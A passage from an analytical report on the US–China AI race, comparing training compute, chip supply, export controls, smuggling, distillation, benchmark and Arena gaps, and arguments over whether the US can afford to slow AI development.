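| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1× |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9× |

Three models are too few to establish a bias, and Epoch's estimates for Meta's Llama models were too high in some cases and too low in others. But overestimates are to be expected if Chinese developers get better benchmark scores from the same compute. Epoch based its estimate for GLM-4-Plus on the model's benchmark scores. If that estimate is too high by as much as the one for DeepSeek-V2 was, GLM-4-Plus was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

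### Compute outside the final training run

Training compute covers only the run that produced the released model. Developers also use compute for experiments, generating training data and training models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of research and development (R&D) compute spending that went to final runs at three companies. Two of them, China's MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed this spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu converted the training compute of each company's released models into dollars, using assumptions about chip utilization and rental prices, and divided the result by the company's total R&D compute spending.

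| Company | R&D compute spending | Period | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |

By these figures, OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on R&D compute, but only about 15 times as much on final runs. It spent about 23 times as much as Z.ai on R&D compute and about 18 times as much on final runs. Comparing only final runs would therefore understate OpenAI's lead in R&D spending by about a fifth for Z.ai and by more than half for MiniMax.

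A company behind the frontier could plausibly spend less on experiments, because it can see what worked for others. MiniMax fits this explanation better than Z.ai does, but three companies are too few to test it. The share of MiniMax's spending that went to final training runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%. Z.ai's total spending mostly leaves out hardware it owns, which makes its share look higher than it is. All three shares are measured in money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher.

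### The chips behind Chinese models

Most of the compute credited to China came from foreign chips. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that developers had used Western hardware to train over 90% of the 130 Chinese language models they examined, which were released between 2017 and 2024. Some of the models came from joint projects with American, British or Australian institutions, which had easier access to such chips, but a clear majority of the others also used Nvidia chips. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, in January 2024.

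Supply is probably the main reason. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, reportedly produced 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips legally entered China. Software is another reason, since developers describe Huawei's programming tools as unstable and poorly documented, and Nvidia's tools had a twelve-year head start. ByteDance and Tencent planned to run finished models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. Huawei has trained language models on its own chips, but Blablová and Rahman found that its disclosed runs used only several thousand of them at a time.

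These figures stop in mid-2025, and the share of Chinese models trained on domestic chips may have risen since. The supply of these chips still limits how far it can rise. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a September 2026 estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia this year.

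## How the figures are used in arguments about a US–China race

People who argue about a US–China AI race rely mostly on chips, compute and test scores, and less on counts of models. Fortune (2026), The Next Web and Fudan University all cite Epoch's counts of notable models via the AI Index. The more detailed policy arguments instead start from how much computing hardware each country has or how many months Chinese models are behind.

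### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models trail American ones in time, using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. On any given day, the lag is the time since the best American score was last no higher than the best Chinese score to date, with scores within one point of each other counted as equal. Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which was 14 months old by then.

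By Epoch's scores, Chinese models were eight months behind US models in December 2025. The best Chinese model, Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3, while OpenAI's o3, released in mid-April, scored 146.8. If Epoch treated scores within 1.5 points as equal, o3 would no longer count as better, and the lag would be about five months, measured from the release of Grok 4 in July. The scores are also uncertain. The confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, which includes the scores of both o3 and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December.

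Other estimates for late 2026 are in the same range, though they aren't ECI values. Dan Wang, writing for the Hoover Institution in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months in November. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

By another measure, the gap has almost disappeared. On the website Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one, and the site turns these votes into ratings. According to the AI Index figures in Fortune, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from more than 300 points in May 2023 to 39 points, or 2.7%, in March 2026.

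The percentage means very little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it without changing how often either model wins. The 39 points are more informative. Under the usual formula for ratings of this kind, they give the probability that a user prefers the American model:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.56

That is close to an even split, but it can still correspond to a lag of several months. According to Epoch AI, voters also preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini around 56% of the time. GPT-5 mini scored 5.8 points lower on the ECI, and by Epoch's method it was nearly four months behind the American frontier at release.

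One likely reason for the difference is that both models can answer many everyday questions well, while benchmarks include problems that only the strongest models can solve. Another is that the capability gap implied by a lag in months depends on how fast the frontier is moving. scaling01 writes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model seven months behind can handle tasks only about 30% as long.

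### The American lead and export controls

Anthropic has argued at length for export controls. Chhabra (2025), speaking for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes the controls as "incredibly successful" and argues that the government should tighten them. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that tighter controls would hold back. Lennart Heim, who researches AI and compute, told TIME that the US clearly leads on most metrics, but that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have."

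The argument is based on the US lead in chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's compute output falls to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027. Epoch AI also estimates that the American lead is large, with 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's AI data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

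This lead is harder to attribute to export controls, because American companies also have much more money to spend. Five of them held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Epoch's training compute data can't separate the two explanations. The break in China's trend came a year before the main American chip controls began, but the fit allowed only one breakpoint and could have missed a later change.

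Smuggling is better evidence that the controls have an effect, since companies would have little reason to smuggle chips if they could legally buy all they wanted. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. By this estimate, the chips that get past the controls make up roughly a third of China's total compute. If the 10% share includes these chips, removing them would raise the American advantage from about 7 to 1 to about 11 to 1.

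China's share of the chips also understates what Chinese companies can use, because it covers only chips located in China. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centers, on chips they couldn't legally import.

Chinese models are only months behind US models despite export controls, which Anthropic attributes to smuggling, rented data centers and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). That may be right, but it makes the argument for controls difficult to test, because a wide gap could be taken as evidence that they work and a narrow gap as evidence that they need tightening. Anthropic does forecast that closing the loopholes could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months. On the ECI, the lead has reached that range only briefly, in the spring of 2024.

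### Whether China is catching up

Other writers start from the narrowing gap but disagree about what to do. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes the AI Index's finding that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead" and warns that America will lose out if policymakers fail to respond. Wang considers the American lead undisputed but only months long, so he wants Americans to put aside their fears of AI and pull further ahead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attacks the export controls. Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that by July 2026 China's advances had left the US facing a major decision about its AI policy.

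The measures don't agree on whether China is catching up:

| Measure | Change in the gap |
|---|---|
| Arena ratings | Narrowed from over 300 points to 39 between May 2023 and March 2026 |
| Notable models per year | Probably narrowed, but China's count did not double |
| Large-scale models | China moved ahead in early 2025 |
| ECI | Eight months in December 2025, against an average of seven |
| Compute of the largest training runs | Widened |

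China has therefore caught up most in the number of large models and in how much users like the best ones, but there is little sign that it is catching up in what the most capable models can do.

A narrowing gap wouldn't show that export controls had failed, either, because one would also have to know how good Chinese models would be if their developers could buy any chips they liked. The call to speed up has a similar weakness, since it doesn't depend much on whether the gap is shrinking. Wang can make it while describing a clear American lead.

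Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 sharpened the disagreement. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 Sol a week earlier, and Anthropic Claude Fable 5 about five weeks earlier. scaling01 rejects the conclusion that Kimi K3 had caught up with the American frontier, which would have cut the lag from months to days. The benchmark results suggest this if taken at face value, scaling01 writes, but one first has to decide what the benchmarks should measure and why the gap matters. A developer can also tune a model for specific tests. Epoch AI considers this a particular risk with distilled models, which may do less well on everything else.

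Chinese commentary is divided too. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record". If that is an Arena figure, it is no lower than March's 2.7%. Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese developer Z.ai, has said the gap may be widening. He has more direct knowledge of the compute shortage than a newspaper does, though he may also have an interest in drawing attention to it.

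### Efficiency and distillation

The compute gap would matter less if Chinese developers could get the same results with less compute. Kyle Chan argued in written testimony to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that China's AI industry is running several races at once. He said it concentrates on efficient models, adoption and physical applications such as robotics, partly because it lacks compute and capital.

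Some of Epoch's data support the idea. Its ECI table includes training compute for a few models from 2025:

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | US | February | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | US | July | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | China | July | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |
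| gpt-oss-120b | US | August | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | US | August | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |

Grok 3 used 88 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-R1 and scored slightly lower. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored almost six points higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with about the same compute. The choice of US models favors China in both comparisons, because Epoch considers Grok 3 inefficient and gpt-oss-120b was never OpenAI's best model. GPT-5 scored highest and used about 14 times as much compute as the Qwen model.

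In April 2026, Epoch AI concluded that efficiency probably couldn't make up for having a tenth of the compute. A saving that both sides can use leaves the ratio between them unchanged. New algorithms may even favor richer companies, which can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Copying published ideas helps everyone, but it takes time. A group of academics needed seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.

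Distillation is more one-sided, because the company with the best model has no stronger model to learn from. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models. Distillation uses little data compared with a full training run. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models takes about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

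It is uncertain how much compute distillation saves. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the 32-billion-parameter version kept most of R1's ability, scoring 62.1% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with R1's 71.5%. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 49.1%. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of how it was trained. From evidence like this, Epoch AI guesses that distillation saves several times the compute but probably not ten times.

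A sixfold saving in training compute would offset the estimated 4.4-fold gap between Qwen3-Max and GPT-5. But Qwen3-Max scored almost five points lower on the ECI, so either the saving was smaller or the compute estimates are wrong. A sixfold saving would not offset the 33-fold gap between Qwen3-Max and Grok 4, although Grok 4 scored only two points higher.

Efficiency therefore explains part of why the capability gap is smaller than the compute gap, but that doesn't show compute has stopped mattering. Distillation helps a company catch up with the leading companies but not overtake them, and they can keep their best models private. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, points out that training a reasoning model usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own trial and error.

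The question was still open in September 2026, when Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI and Lambert discussed on Lambert's podcast how far behind Chinese models are and whether distillation explains the gap. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Lambert (2026) said a main takeaway was how uncertain they both were about where AI is heading. An American crackdown on distillation may provide some evidence of its role in the gap. But Ahmed lists both the crackdown and export controls among the pressures on Chinese developers, so if the lag grows, it will be hard to tell which one caused it.

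### Whether the US can afford to slow down

Some people want American companies to develop AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told ChinaTalk that export controls could give the US time for this. He said that if the US were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months on safety. He later called for slowing down now in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), and wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

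The lead in capabilities is too short for that by itself. If China is eight months behind and keeps its pace, a six-month US delay would leave a two-month lead, and a year's delay would put China ahead. Epoch's two-year figure from January 2025 was for training compute. Amodei's plan also calls for coordination among companies in democratic countries and, if possible, with authoritarian governments.

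Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is compute, not the lead in months. The US has about nine times as much compute as China, he writes, and would keep that advantage if it slowed its research and went on deploying AI. If China put half of its 1 unit of compute into research and the US matched that amount from its 9, the US would have 17 times as much left as China, or 15 times if three American companies each matched China's research. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a related argument about regulation. It estimates that the safety rules proposed so far would cost 1–2%, compared with a tenfold compute advantage.

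These national totals matter less if the race depends on the compute behind a single project. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks would make its research 1.9 times as fast. China could also pool its compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China puts 10% of the world's compute into one national effort, while the leading American company has 15–20%.

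| What is compared | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute by location, since 2022 | 7× | Epoch AI |
| National compute capacity, November 2026 | about 7× | Freedom Frequency |
| National compute, October 2026 | about 9× | Parrack |
| National compute | 10× | Astral Codex Ten |
| National compute if the US tightens controls | about 11× | Anthropic |
| One leading laboratory in each country | about 3.5× | Parrack |
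| Leading US company and a pooled Chinese project | 1.5–2× | AI Futures Project |

The scenario assumes that China has 15% of the world's compute, while Epoch estimates 10%. These figures are fairly close, so the argument depends more on whether China pools its compute than on which figure is right. If China had 10% and pooled the same two-thirds of it, the leading American company would have 2.3 to 3 times as much compute as the pool.

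Parrack's argument also depends on how much compute speeds up research. Denain said in September that what OpenAI and Anthropic had published was not especially strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. In November, the evaluator METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. That strengthens Parrack's case for the value of compute, but it also means that more progress is lost in each month of delay.

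A slowdown would threaten the US lead less if China joined it. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that the US needs to make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return. The public response in China was not encouraging. Chinese experts cited in Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) said both sides of the American debate were trying to contain China. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) reported similar objections to Amodei's essay, which also called for restrictions on China. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, seems to have taken both stories from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

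In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (December 2026) proposed asking instead what the gap would be if the US slowed down. They distinguish the capabilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the US through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes. If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American models, it will slow when American progress does, and subtracting the length of the US slowdown from the current lead exaggerates the risk. If Chinese progress is mostly homegrown, China could use the time to catch up. An eight-month lag is compatible with either case. tilmanr and Schaeffer give distillation particular attention because its effect is plausibly large and it may be easier to stop than the other routes.
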